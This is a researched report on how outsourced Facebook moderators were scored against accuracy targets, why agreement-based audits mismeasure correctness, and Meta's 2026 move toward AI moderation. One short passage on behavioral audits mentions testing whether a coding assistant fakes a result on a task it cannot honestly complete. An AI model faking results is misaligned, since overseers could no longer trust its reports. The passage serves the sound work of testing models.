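# Accuracy Targets for Outsourced Content Moderators and the Gaming of Quality Audits

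## How outsourced moderators are audited

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up on a social media platform and which come down. Software handles part of it, and people handle the rest. They compare posts that users or automated filters have flagged with the platform's rules, then remove each post, leave it alone or put a warning over it. At the largest platforms, most of these people have worked for vendors, outside firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and CPL that supply moderators under contract. The platform checks their work through audits, in which a second person reviews a sample of a moderator's decisions and marks each one right or wrong. The moderator's accuracy score is the share of those decisions marked right.

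In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a study for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Barrett (2020) counted 15,000 moderators for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter. Users and filters were flagging more than three million items a day on Facebook.

Around 2009, a dozen Facebook employees moderated content in-house from a single page of rules. By 2010 they could no longer keep up with the volume of complaints, and the company turned to contractors. Dave Willner, a member of that early team, told Barrett that Facebook did so for cost and flexibility, with little debate. *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a New York Times investigation that ran in The Irish Times, adds tax and regulatory benefits, and the freedom to grow or shrink quickly in regions where Facebook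 had no offices or language expertise. In February 2019, Facebook's vice president of global operations, Osofsky, gave the company's own explanation in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*. He emphasizes speed, experience and languages and doesn't mention cost. But cost can't have been a small consideration, since a moderator at Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona, earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock.

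Outsourcing also distanced the platform from the work. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president who oversaw the vendors, told Barrett that his company left the moderators' day-to-day management to its partners. A platform that doesn't manage moderators directly needs another way to know how well they are doing the job. An accuracy score is convenient because it summarizes the work of a site with hundreds of moderators in one number that managers can compare from month to month.

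### From queue to score

Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, described the process at Phoenix for The Verge after interviewing a dozen current and former Cognizant employees. About 1,000 people moderated posts there. When moderators were unsure of a rule, a subject matter expert helped them. These experts were also contractors, but they knew the policies better and earned an extra dollar an hour. The auditors, known as QAs (for quality assurance), also worked for Cognizant and earned a dollar an hour more than the moderators. Facebook's full-time staff checked some of the auditors' marks.

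Newton follows one moderator under the pseudonym Miguel. At the start of his shift, Miguel finds a free desk, logs in to a program called the Single Review Tool and clicks a button to open the queue. He has no phone, pen or paper, because Cognizant worries that moderators might copy down users' personal information. The posts come in no particular order, so a racist joke may precede a video of a murder.

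For each post, Miguel decides whether it breaks the rules and, if it does, selects a reason code that identifies the rule. A post that insults a classmate with a racial slur could be removed as bullying or hate speech. If Miguel picks one and the auditor picks the other, Miguel gets an error even though he was right to remove the post.

He spends less than 30 seconds on each item and reviews up to 400 a day. Cognizant set him no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when his count fell into the 200s, so calling over an expert took time he needed to keep his count up. Christopher Gray, who moderated for CPL in Dublin, told Barrett that he handled 600 to 800 items in a typical shift. His colleague Valera Zaicev had 60 to 80 a day while he worked on Russian-language material in Facebook's building, then 350 after he moved to a CPL building two miles away. Facebook said that its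 vendors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

Miguel makes about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selects 50 or 60 of them, or between 3 and 4 percent, and a Cognizant auditor marks each one. Miguel can contest a mark against him. Facebook employees then audit a subset of the auditor's marks. The accuracy score is based on both layers of review, though Newton gives no formula for combining them. The score measures how often the auditor agreed with Miguel, which is not quite the same as how often he was right.

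### The rules behind a decision

Facebook's policy team, which had more than 100 members by 2020, wrote very detailed rules. Monika Bickert, who led the team, told Barrett that the aim was to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Miguel's job was supposed to be looking up the answer, but he had to look in several places.

Besides the public community standards, moderators had a longer internal version with more detail on difficult cases, and a 15,000-word supplement, "Known Questions", with commentary on the hardest ones. For a time they had to cross-reference the supplement daily as a separate document, but in 2018 Facebook merged it into the internal rules to make it easier to search. The distinctions could be narrow: for example, a call to sterilize autistic people stayed up because autism was not on the list of protected characteristics, but the same remark about men would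 have come down. "I hate all men" broke the rules, but in January 2019 Facebook told moderators to allow it if the writer had just mentioned a breakup.

Official policy changes usually arrived every other Wednesday, and smaller pieces of guidance came almost daily, often as posts on Workplace, Facebook's social network for internal company use. Workplace ranked posts by engagement rather than date. After a mass shooting, managers might tell moderators to remove a video and a few hours later tell them to leave it up, and a moderator would follow whichever post appeared at the top of the feed. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes by following an outdated post. Such a mistake lowers a moderator's score like any other, even though it is weak evidence of poor judgment.

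During breaking news, moderators also consulted one another to try to reach a consensus on whether to remove a graphic image. They sometimes settled on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor correcting it. Cognizant made up its own rules for cases the written ones didn't cover. Three former moderators recalled a team leader ruling that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers visibly pressed into the skin.

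Facebook could have settled such questions itself, but few of them seem to have reached it. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising issues with Facebook. A former Accenture moderator in Austin, Texas, told The Irish Times that workers who contacted Facebook directly risked a reprimand; Facebook replied that anyone filtering content could escalate a concern. When Zaicev worked in Facebook's own building, he could ask full-time employees who specialized in his region. At his next office, he told Barrett, the CPL supervisors knew no more than the moderators did and sometimes less.

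Training did not close the gap for everyone. In Vice's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators*, a June 2018 interview, Facebook's head of moderator training described shadowing experienced colleagues, a curriculum of several weeks, and a practice queue where mistakes did no harm. Newton reported about four weeks of training in Phoenix, while Gray remembered eight days of PowerPoint.

### Targets and penalties

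Facebook told its vendors to prioritize accuracy over every other measure, but the level of accuracy it wanted is hard to determine.

Newton reported in February 2019 that the Phoenix site had an accuracy target of 95 percent but had never stayed at that level for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was around 92 when he published. By Facebook's own account, this was not unusual. Mark Zuckerberg had written in November 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than 10 percent of cases. If he was counting errors in the same way, vendors had to cut them by at least half to reach 95 percent.

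In June 2019 Newton published a second investigation, this time of Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, where 800 people worked and the accuracy target was 98 percent. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) reported the figure the same day, and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local paper, repeated that the site regularly fell short. According to Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, Cognizant's contract required the 98 percent, and Tampa was among the lowest-performing sites in North America. All three summarize Newton's investigation, so they amount to one piece of evidence. A year later, however, Barrett reported from his own interviews that Facebook generally set its sites a goal of 98 percent. The 2021 Irish Times article suggests the lower target of 95 percent, since Accenture employees said that the firm could fire moderators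 who made mistakes more than 5 percent of the time.

Evidence from Dublin makes it doubtful that Facebook simply raised the target in the spring of 2019. Gray joined CPL in 2017 and worked there for nine months. He and another moderator there, Sean Burke, told Barrett that CPL let them go because their accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s. That figure is vague, but it suggests that Dublin already had a target above 95 percent by 2018. Targets may have differed between contracts, or Facebook may have held whole sites to 98 percent while some vendors accepted slightly less from individual moderators. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

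A 98 percent accuracy target is much stricter than a 95 percent target. In a weekly sample of 50 decisions, a moderator can make two errors and still meet the 95 percent target, but only one error is allowed at 98 percent. In a sample of 60, the limits are three errors at 95 percent and one at 98 percent.

At Phoenix, moderators risked losing their jobs if their accuracy fell below 95 percent. Cognizant first offered coaching and a remedial program, but three former moderators told Newton that the program was often a pretext for easing people out. In Fresh Air's *For Facebook Content Moderators, Traumatizing Material Is A Job Hazard*, a radio interview about both Cognizant sites, Newton said that even a handful of mistakes in a week could put someone on a performance improvement plan, and that they could then lose their job.

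Facebook described a gentler system. Its spokeswoman Carolyn Glanville told Vice that there were probably very few cases of anyone losing a job for making a mistake, and that errors led to retraining or to a second look at the policy or the software. She declined to give accuracy figures, saying no number would ever satisfy the public. Her account is compatible with the moderators' to some extent, because vendors didn't fire people for one mistake but could fire them for a run of mistakes. The moderators' account is better supported, since it comes from several sites and from people who worked for three different vendors, although some of them, including Gray, were in litigation with Facebook or considering it.

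### The vendors' contracts

The vendors had a lot of money at stake. Cognizant had a two-year contract worth $200 million, according to CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*, which took the figure from The Verge and a former employee. Facebook's contracts with Accenture, for moderation and other services, were worth at least $500 million a year, and Accenture supplied more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers. TaskUs, a smaller firm, got a third of its business from Facebook.

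There is no good evidence on whether a vendor's fee depended on its score. Osofsky writes that the contracts required decent facilities, wellness breaks and psychological support, and that Facebook discussed each vendor's performance in weekly calls and in monthly and quarterly reviews. Former and current Accenture employees spoke of demanding performance goals. None of them describes a bonus for reaching the accuracy target or a deduction for missing it, but contracts of this kind are seldom public, so this is only weak evidence that no such terms existed.

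Cognizant's departure does not help answer the question either, because it does not look like a case of a client dropping a vendor over its scores. In the autumn of 2019, the firm announced that it would give up content moderation, which it had also done for Google and Twitter, as Newton (2019) reported in *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*. Two of its sites had spent years below target, but Cognizant said it was leaving because the work did not fit its strategy. The announcement also followed months of bad publicity about working conditions. By Cognizant's own estimate, leaving cost it at least $240 million in revenue.

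### Moderation in 2026

Vendors have worked for most of the large platforms. According to The New York Times' *The Silent Partner Cleaning up Facebook for $500 Million a Year*, Accenture used its experience with Facebook to win moderation contracts from YouTube, Twitter and Pinterest. The changes of the past year concern Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the other platforms may not have moved at the same speed.

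In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture among the firms that had supplied its moderators. Each AI system would take over only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. People would continue to make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, and experts would design, train, oversee and evaluate the AI systems. The announcement includes no accuracy target for the people or the AI systems.

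The pace had picked up by June, when AI was already doing half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, 2026). The headline of Hutchinson's article, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, somewhat overstates the plan. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90 percent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, which is not the same as dismissing 90 percent of the reviewers.

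This 90 percent is separate from an older figure. In 2021, AI already accounted for more than 90 percent of the objectionable material that Facebook and Instagram removed, and the vendors' moderators dealt with what it missed. The new plan gives AI some of the moderators' work too. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes it as rerouting requests for human review to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

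Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well this is going. In November employees told The Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some of them half their former size, and that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24, reports these complaints and Meta's reply that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the same reply in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both sides could be right, since an average can improve while the hard cases get worse. In March Meta had reported that its AI made over 60 percent fewer mistakes than the review teams in one category, adult sexual solicitation.

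A claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes depends on someone having decided what counts as a mistake. Meta has its experts do the measuring. Auditing has therefore survived the change, but it increasingly means checking a machine's decisions, and some of the people who remain do work closer to the QA's old job than to Miguel's.

### Behavioral audits of AI models

Developers of AI models also audit conduct by sampling it. In a behavioral audit, a tester puts a model in chosen situations, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, marks its responses against a standard of conduct. For example, the tester might give a coding assistant a task that it cannot complete honestly, to see whether it admits this or fakes a result. Developers can use the marks to decide whether a model is fit for release, or to train it to give more of the responses that score well. The situations in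 a behavioral audit are usually staged, whereas in Phoenix, Facebook sampled real work that Miguel had already done.

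## What the accuracy score measures

The accuracy score is the rate at which an auditor agrees with a moderator's decisions. If an auditor accepts 52 of Miguel's 55 sampled decisions in a week, Miguel scores 94.5 percent before any disputes, even if both of them were wrong about some of the 52. "This number is fake," Miguel told Newton. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant counted the decision as correct because they had agreed.

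A Facebook employee who re-audited the heroin post could have overruled both the moderator and the auditor. But Facebook checked only part of the auditor's already small sample, so the post would have had to be selected twice. Even then, the employee's decision would only have been one more person's reading, because there was no answer key to check it against.

### Agreement and correctness

Auditors can misread Facebook's written policy, and the policy itself can be wrong. A 95 percent accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a site follows the policy 95 percent of the time, or that it makes the right decision that often, as people who hear the score will probably assume.

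An auditor's reading of the policy could differ from the written text, as with the Cognizant team leader's improvised rule about images of choking. Facebook's standards contained no such rule, so a moderator who ignored it would have been following the written policy, but an auditor who followed the team leader would still have given him an error.

Following the written policy can lead to the wrong decision. Barrett recounts that in 2016 Facebook removed a 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam, which had won a Pulitzer Prize but broke the rules on nudity. After an outcry, Facebook restored it and made an exception for newsworthy images. A moderator who removed the photograph before then was applying the policy correctly, and a fair auditor would have agreed, even though Facebook later concluded that it should have stayed up. TSPA's *Content Moderation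 Quality Assurance*, a guide from a trade body for people who do this work, lists policy that doesn't match its goals first among the likely causes of a widespread fall in quality.

The same guide describes quality sampling as a second review to find out whether the first decision was correct, which assumes the second reviewer is right. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found a case in which the checkers were wrong. They recorded 112 students in India speaking English, hired people to transcribe the recordings, and used the transcripts to test speech recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The software seemed to do worse with rural speakers. But the transcribers, who came from cities, had tidied up the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to, so the software was marked wrong for writing down what the students had said. Once the researchers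 corrected the transcripts, the gap between rural and urban speakers disappeared.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) estimates how often agreement with a human moderator differs from compliance with written policy. The study compared an AI model's decisions about Reddit posts with a human moderator's, then used a second AI model to judge whether each of the first model's decisions followed from the written rules. In a sample of 19,899 decisions, chosen to include many contested ones, the first model and the human disagreed 6,760 times. The second model found that the rules supported the first model in 5,449 of those cases, or about 80 percent. An audit based on agreement would have marked them all as errors. The sample also included cases like Miguel's heroin sale, in which the human and the first model agreed on a decision that the second model could not justify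 from the rules. These made up about 6 percent of the sample.

These percentages are rough. "Defensible" is a generous standard, since the rules may support both removing and approving the same post, and the judge was an AI model. The researchers checked the model against people by having 121 respondents rate 30 of the cases. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.66, which is respectable but still allows for many mistakes on individual cases.

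An accuracy score also gives every error the same weight. Missing a heroin sale lowers a moderator's score as much as choosing the wrong reason code for a correct removal. TSPA notes that the harm from an error varies enormously, and that wrongly banning a user who left years ago matters much less than wrongly banning a business that depends on the platform every day. Two moderators with the same score may have done very different amounts of damage.

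### The case for scoring agreement

Agreement is still valuable because two people who post the same insult should be treated the same way, whichever moderator reviews their posts. Users can adapt to a strict rule, but only if reviewers apply it consistently.

Facebook meant its internal guidelines to reduce subjectivity and make reviewers' decisions as consistent as possible, according to Mark Zuckerberg's November 2018 note on moderation, which a file from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) reproduces. The public rule against glorifying violence, for example, came with a list of 18 types of image to remove, including visible internal organs and burning people. Monika Bickert, the head of the policy team, told Barrett that only this kind of specificity let Facebook apply its policies to billions of posts a day.

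Dave Willner, the early Facebook moderator who had described the turn to contractors, later gave a fuller version of the argument in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), which presents a small AI model that labels posts according to whatever written policy a user supplies. He and his colleagues write that platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use discretion, because only a tiny fraction of posts are worth the time to examine carefully, so the rules for these reviewers have to be close to black and white. Willner and his colleagues call a policy deterministic to the extent that readers working independently reach the same conclusions about the same posts.

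On this account, agreement tests the policy. If two careful people reach opposite conclusions from the same rule, the rule is probably at fault and somebody should rewrite it. Facebook's vendors instead used agreement to test the moderator. When Miguel and his auditor disagreed, Miguel lost the point, whether the fault lay with him, the auditor or the text. Scoring agreement is easy to defend as a way to find bad rules, but using it to find bad moderators depends on the rules already being good.

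In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of experts in measurement, statistics, criminology and governance. Plumb (2019), writing for the company in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reports that the group found Facebook's accuracy audits well designed, "if executed as described". The finding depends on that condition because the group worked from Facebook's confidential descriptions and did not audit the underlying data.

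The group also recommended that Facebook publish its accuracy rates, but Facebook was reluctant. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that reasonable people might disagree about whether some posts break the rules, which makes it hard to define an accurate decision. The company was working to make its rules less ambiguous, but it expected that some posts would always be unclear and was looking for a measure of accuracy that could account for them. This answer is sensible but awkward, because vendors had already let moderators go for low accuracy scores by the time Facebook gave it in May 2019.

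Facebook also rejected a proposal to compare reviewers' judgments with users' own interpretations of the rules, arguing that users often don't know or understand the rules. That is reasonable too if the aim is to apply one policy consistently, but it meant that Facebook measured accuracy only against its own interpretation.

### How benign posts raise the score

If 90 percent of the posts in a queue are benign, a moderator who clicks "ignore" on every post without looking will agree with a careful auditor 90 percent of the time. That is close to the score for Phoenix as a whole, which was about 92 percent.

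The 90 percent is an assumption, since Facebook has not published the figure for its vendors' queues, but most reported posts do seem to be harmless. A policy manager at Phoenix told Newton that most of what his team saw was very mild, and that people often reported pictures just because they didn't want to see them. Facebook also says that it could act on only a very low share of users' reports. A supervisor would soon notice a moderator who never removed anything, but one who chose "ignore" whenever a post was difficult would be harder to spot and would lose few points.

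Statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two people with the agreement they would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance would produce. Take a moderator and an auditor who agree on 95 percent of posts and who each mark 10 percent as violating. For 1,000 posts, their decisions look like this:

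| | Auditor: violating | Auditor: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator: violating | 75 | 25 |
| Moderator: benign | 25 | 875 |

By chance, both would call a post violating 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and benign 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82 percent, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72. For the moderator who always clicks "ignore", observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90 percent, so his kappa is 0.

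Reason codes hardly change the result. If the two must also agree on the reason for removal, chance agreement on violating posts falls below 1 percent, but chance agreement on benign posts stays at 81 percent. If they still agree on 95 percent of posts, kappa could rise to at most 0.74.

The table is more informative than the coefficient. This moderator meets a 95 percent target, but Facebook hired him to remove violating posts, and the auditor rejects 25 of his 100 removals. He also left up 25 of the 100 posts that the auditor would have removed.

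Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are. With the same 95 percent agreement, it would be 0.90 if each side marked half the posts as violating, but only 0.47 if each marked 5 percent. A manager therefore could not fairly use one kappa target for both a pornography queue and a queue of mostly harmless complaints. Kappa also doesn't help with the heroin sale, because two people who make the same mistakes will have a high kappa.

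OpenAI faced the problem of rare violations when it hired people to label text for its moderation software. Only 0.04 percent of the user prompts it sampled involved self-harm, so someone who labeled every prompt as free of self-harm would have agreed with a perfect auditor 99.96 percent of the time. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rejected the rate of agreement between annotators and auditors as a measure of quality because it could be arbitrarily high.

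They used the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of posts marked as violating that really are violating, and recall is the share of violating posts that the annotator caught. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the table above, precision and recall are both 75 percent, so F1 is 0.75. F1 does not count the 875 posts that both people found benign, so nobody can raise it by getting easy posts right.

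For each category, Markov and colleagues picked 10 texts that annotators had labeled as undesired, to look for false alarms, and 10 that their software rated more likely than not to be undesired, to look for misses. Random sampling would have been wasteful, since most samples would contain no violations. Because they scored each category separately, they could see which one an annotator needed more training on. They also held regular sessions on the cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, and used them to clarify the instructions. The sample was small, and the method still treated the auditor's labels as correct, but it directed the auditor's time to decisions where a mistake was likely.

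F1 also allows a comparison between Facebook's 98 percent target and the standard that Chakrabarti and colleagues set for a clear policy, an F1 of at least 0.9 between human readers. If the moderator and the auditor each mark 10 percent of posts as violating, 98 percent agreement corresponds to an F1 of exactly 0.9. In that case the two standards are equally strict, which suggests that 98 percent is not an absurd target for moderators with deterministic rules.

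The difference is in the rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues used only English text and yes-or-no decisions, and avoided any policy that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended. They revised each policy until an AI labeler gave nearly the same answers under two wordings of it. They also concede that highly subjective categories may never reach 0.9. Facebook's moderators had to review images and video in dozens of languages, choose from a long list of reason codes, and decide whether someone was using a slur or condemning it.

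These measures count different things, so comparing them requires care. O'Herlihy and Català report that the share of defensible decisions on Reddit was 33 to 46.6 percentage points higher than the model's F1 score, and they attribute the gap to measuring agreement rather than defensibility. Part of the gap arises because F1 leaves out posts that both sides approved, while the defensible share includes them. In their contested sample, raw agreement was about 66 percent and 87.3 percent of decisions were defensible, which is a smaller but still large gap of about 21 points.

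In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Google researchers Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) measured how often three reviewers all agreed when answering a nine-question rubric about each of 1,528 products. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, which extends the correction for chance to any fixed number of reviewers. Kappa was 0.48 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.65 across the four questions they report. When reviewers agree on one question but barely do better than chance on another, the second question is probably badly designed. The data are synthetic, so the figures are no evidence about real reviewers, but a vendor in Phoenix could have used the same method on each rule to find out which ones were lowering everyone's scores.

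Yang and colleagues also suggest that people may review differently when they can see an earlier reviewer's answer. An auditor who marks a moderator's decision right or wrong has presumably seen it. If seeing the decision makes auditors more likely to agree with it, accuracy scores are higher than they would be if auditors judged each post without seeing it.

### The ceiling that ambiguity sets

When auditors disagree among themselves, no moderator can agree with all of them, which limits accuracy scores regardless of the moderator's skill.

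If a site assigns auditors at random, a moderator's chance of getting the point for a post is the share of the site's auditors who would give it the same label, including the reason code. His chance is highest when he chooses the most common label among the auditors. His best expected score over a whole queue is therefore the average, across posts, of the share of auditors who would choose the most common label.

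If 85 percent of posts are clear enough that every auditor gives them the same label, and auditors split 60 to 40 on the other 15 percent, a flawless moderator would average 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94, or 94 percent. A site staffed entirely by flawless moderators would then miss a 95 percent target nearly every week.

To reach 94 percent, a moderator has to give the label that most auditors would give, but he doesn't need to know whether it is right. If the minority of auditors have the better reading of the policy on all the unclear posts, a moderator who reads the policy equally well will average 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 91 percent, three points less than a colleague who goes with the majority. An average auditor who went back to moderating would also fall short of 94 percent. He would agree with a randomly chosen colleague on 52 percent of the unclear posts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), for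 a total of 92.8 percent.

With a 60/40 split, moderators can meet a 95 percent target only if no more than 12.5 percent of posts are unclear. For a 98 percent target, the limit is 5 percent. Reason codes lower these limits, because auditors who all want a post removed may still choose different codes. Simple mistakes by auditors lower them too.

Facebook has not released an estimate of how many posts are unclear in practice. On Reddit, O'Herlihy and Català found that the rules could also have supported the opposite decision in 18.3 percent of cases in a random sample from 398 communities. Facebook's rules probably left fewer cases open to either decision, because they are much longer and Reddit keeps its rules flexible on purpose.

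The researchers tested the effect of longer rules on 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have been refining their rules for more than a decade. The AI auditor judged the same decisions three times. With only the titles of the rules, 18.2 percent of decisions were ambiguous. This fell to 8.8 percent with brief descriptions added, and to 7.4 percent with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. Facebook was therefore right that detail reduces ambiguity, but most of the improvement came from the brief descriptions.

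If human auditors split 60/40 on those ambiguous posts, the ceiling would rise from about 92.7 percent with titles alone to 97 percent with the full text, still below a 98 percent target. If they split 75/25, the ceiling with the full text would be just over 98 percent. Nobody has measured the split, and auditors who work together may settle on one answer where the text allows two. That would raise the ceiling without making the policy clearer, and moderators would have to learn the shared answer from somewhere other than the policy.

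### The luck of a weekly sample

Another problem with Miguel's weekly score is that it rests on so few decisions. Yang and colleagues suggest using the binomial distribution to work out how far a sample's error rate may be from the rate in the full set. For Miguel's 52 out of 55, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 85 to 99 percent. A manager can't tell from that score whether Miguel is one of the weakest moderators on the floor or one of the best.

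The same distribution gives the chance that a moderator ends up on the wrong side of a target. With 55 audited decisions, a moderator can have two errors and still meet a 95 percent target, or one error and still meet a 98 percent target. The calculation below assumes that every decision has the same, independent chance of being marked as an error. A moderator's true rate is the score he would get if an auditor checked all his work. The last column shows the results if the vendor judged four weeks together.

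| True rate | Target | Result | One week (55 decisions) | Four weeks (220 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | Misses | 22.8% | 3.5% |
| 92% | 95% | Passes | 17.3% | 5.8% |
| 98% | 98% | Misses | 30.1% | 45.0% |

A moderator whose true rate is 97 percent, above the target, will miss it in nearly one week out of four and has a 65 percent chance of missing it at least once in four weeks. A moderator at 92 percent will meet it in about one week out of six. If a handful of errors in one week could put someone on a performance plan, as Newton said on the radio, then some good moderators must have been put on one by chance.

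The exact sample size strongly affects a moderator's chance of missing the target. With 60 decisions, a 95 percent target allows a third error, and the 97 percent moderator's chance of missing it drops from 23 percent to about 11 percent. Facebook sampled "50 or 60" decisions, so two equally good moderators could have faced quite different odds in the same week.

Pooling four weeks of scores removes most of the luck for moderators whose true accuracy is well above or below the target. It doesn't help a moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 98 percent when the target is also 98 percent. His chance of missing the target approaches one half as the sample grows, so to pass reliably he would have to be more accurate than the target requires. The published accounts don't establish whether vendors pooled scores before disciplining anyone.

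The margin of error is much smaller for a whole site. Phoenix had about 1,000 moderators, so at 55 decisions each, auditors would have checked 55,000 a week. At that sample size, a score of 92 percent has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain why the site was three points below its target.

The margin of error would be wider if the site's official score depended mainly on the decisions that Facebook's own employees re-audited. At one point Newton describes accuracy as those employees' agreement with the contractors, but doesn't say how many decisions they checked. If they checked one in a hundred, the margin would be about 2.3 points, still less than the shortfall. Errors also come in clusters, for example when dozens of moderators follow the same outdated post on Workplace, and clustering makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. But the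 clustering would have to be extreme to widen the margin from 0.2 points to three.

The gap between Phoenix's accuracy score and its target was therefore real, but its cause is less certain. Moderators may have made too many mistakes, or the rules may have left too many posts unclear for anyone to reach 95 percent. A larger sample would give a more precise measure of the gap but would not show which explanation is right. To find out, Facebook would have had to give the same posts to several auditors independently and see how often they agreed.

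### The targets and the 2018 error estimate

Zuckerberg's admission that moderators were often wrong is the best public indication of what Facebook believed about their accuracy. In his note, Zuckerberg put the rate of wrong calls at more than one in ten "depending on the type of content", a qualification that people usually omit. The rate may have been much lower for other types, so the figure is not an average for all moderation.

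Barrett leaves out the qualification when he applies a 10 percent error rate to three million posts a day and gets 300,000 mistakes. The note's figure of more than two million reviews a day would give more than 200,000. Both totals give a fair sense of the scale but are not reliable counts.

Zuckerberg attributes the vast majority of the mistakes to errors in enforcing the finer points of the policies rather than disagreements about what the policies should be. He doesn't explain how Facebook identified mistakes. If it relied on audits, a mistake was a decision an auditor disagreed with, and some of the mistakes were decisions about unclear posts, where another auditor might have agreed with the moderator.

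If the estimate is accurate, the 98 percent target looks very ambitious. A team that was wrong in 10 percent of cases would have had to eliminate four fifths of its errors to reach it, compared with half to reach 95 percent.

A moderator's score can exceed his real accuracy only if the auditor makes some of the same mistakes, as Miguel's auditor would about the heroin, or if the moderator wins back points in disputes. Suppose he makes the right decision on 90 percent of posts and each post allows only two answers. An auditor who is always right will agree with him 90 percent of the time. If the auditor also errs on 10 percent of posts, independently of him, they will agree on only 82 percent. If a site's score rose from 90 to 98 percent without better decisions, the entire gain would have come from shared mistakes and disputes.

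Meta has recently begun to publish figures that can be compared with the 2018 estimate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. The report also gives the company's precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Social Media Today, a trade news site, quotes this as more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram.

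The first figure sounds far better than the second because it divides the mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, almost none of which anyone wanted to remove. Precision is closer to what Zuckerberg was describing, and it is consistent with an error rate of up to one in ten on Facebook and slightly more on Instagram. But it covers removals by software as well as by people, so it can't show whether moderators have improved since 2018. Both figures count mistakes only among posts that Meta took down, so a post selling heroin that stays up doesn't affect either one.

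## Disputes over contested scores

Moderators can appeal the errors auditors mark against them, and a single successful appeal can raise a score from below the target to above it. For example, a moderator with a 98 percent target who is marked wrong on two of the 55 decisions sampled in a week scores 96.4 percent. Overturning one of those errors raises the score to 98.2 percent.

Christopher Gray, the former CPL moderator in Dublin, described a similar position in a public talk reported in The Irish Times' *Life as a Facebook moderator*. He said that auditors typically checked 200 to 250 of his decisions a month and that a moderator might get one error a week. That works out to a score of about 98 percent, which was his target. "You spend the week trying to get those back," he said.

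### How an appeal worked

At Phoenix, a moderator appealed to the auditor who had marked the error. If the auditor changed his mind, the moderator "got the point back". Until then, as Newton puts it, an error was whatever the auditor said it was. Newton mentions no penalty for losing an appeal, so it made sense for moderators to contest every error, including those marked correctly.

Shortly before Newton published in February 2019, Cognizant began requiring one of the site's subject matter experts to approve an appeal before the auditor saw it. This probably spared auditors some hopeless cases, but it also meant that a moderator had to persuade two Cognizant employees instead of one.

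Moderators who had lost too many points could escalate their appeals to Facebook for a final decision. Newton heard that Facebook did not always clear the backlog in time, so Cognizant fired some moderators while their appeals were pending. He doesn't say how many, or whether anyone won an appeal after being fired.

A backlog is not surprising at this scale. With roughly 55,000 audited decisions a week, a site score of 92 percent meant that around 4,400 errors still stood after appeals to the auditors. If moderators had escalated only one in twenty of those, Facebook would have had to settle 220 cases a week from Phoenix alone.

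### Phoenix, Tampa and Dublin

Cognizant officially barred moderators from lobbying auditors to reverse a mark, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One of them, whom he calls Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting by his car at the end of the day. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a mark, and some threatened to beat him up. One of these arguments was about whether a photograph showed a full areola.

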